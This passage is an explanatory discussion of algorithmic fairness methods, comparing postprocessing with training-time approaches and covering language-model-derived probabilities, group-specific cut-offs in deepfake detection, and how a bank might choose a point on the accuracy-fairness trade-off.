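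In Xian and Zhao's comparison on five tasks, including BIOS, training-time methods could reach higher accuracy, while postprocessing usually reached higher fairness, especially on tasks with more than two classes. The comparison favoured the training-time methods on accuracy, so the apparent crossing of the curves may not be a counterexample to Cruz and Hardt. Xian and Zhao set aside part of the data for postprocessing but let the training-time methods train on that part too. On BIOS, this gave them 25% more biographies to train on, and on the two smallest datasets it gave them twice as much training data. Xian and Zhao also did not unprocess the training-time models, so the higher accuracy may have come from better scores.

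Scores from language models can be far from ideal. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) asked models such as GPT-4o for the probability of each label and each group, then used those probabilities to train a fair classifier. This works even when the model's owner reveals nothing else about it. On BIOS, one model's answers identified gender with 99.6% accuracy, averaged over men and women, so not being told a person's gender is hardly an obstacle there.

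But the language models' probabilities left out useful information. On a text version of the Adult dataset, they worked best with fewer than 1,000 training examples. With more examples, their performance levelled off, and classifiers trained on the models' internal representations did better. Xian and colleagues think a language model's probabilities are unlikely to be ideal in practice.

*Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) applies group cut-offs to images, choosing them to maximize the accuracy of the worst-off group. If group labels are missing, it sorts the faces into clusters and gives each cluster its own cut-off. Each group's accuracy depends only on its own cut-off, so the method amounts to choosing the most accurate cut-off for each group separately. This can help if the scores are badly calibrated for some groups, but if they are calibrated for every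 group, the same cut-off is best for all of them.

The evidence for postprocessing is therefore strongest on large tabular datasets, when the decision maker knows each person's group and is allowed to use it. How it compares with other methods on text and images will remain unknown until someone unprocesses the competing models there too.

### Which point on the frontier?

Even when a method can reach every point on the frontier, its user still has to choose one. The invented bank can have a gap of 25 points with 78.5% accuracy, 12.5 points with 78.0%, or 4.2 points with 77.5%. Moving from the first option to the second loses 0.04 points of accuracy for each point by which the gap narrows, and moving from the second to the third loses 0.06. If the bank is willing to give up at most 0.03 points of accuracy per point of gap, it should keep a single cut-off. If it would give up 0.05, it should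 raise group A's cut-off, and if it would give up 0.10, it should also lower group B's. The bank can calculate these trade-offs from the scores and the theorems, but it can't derive from them how much accuracy it should be willing to give up.
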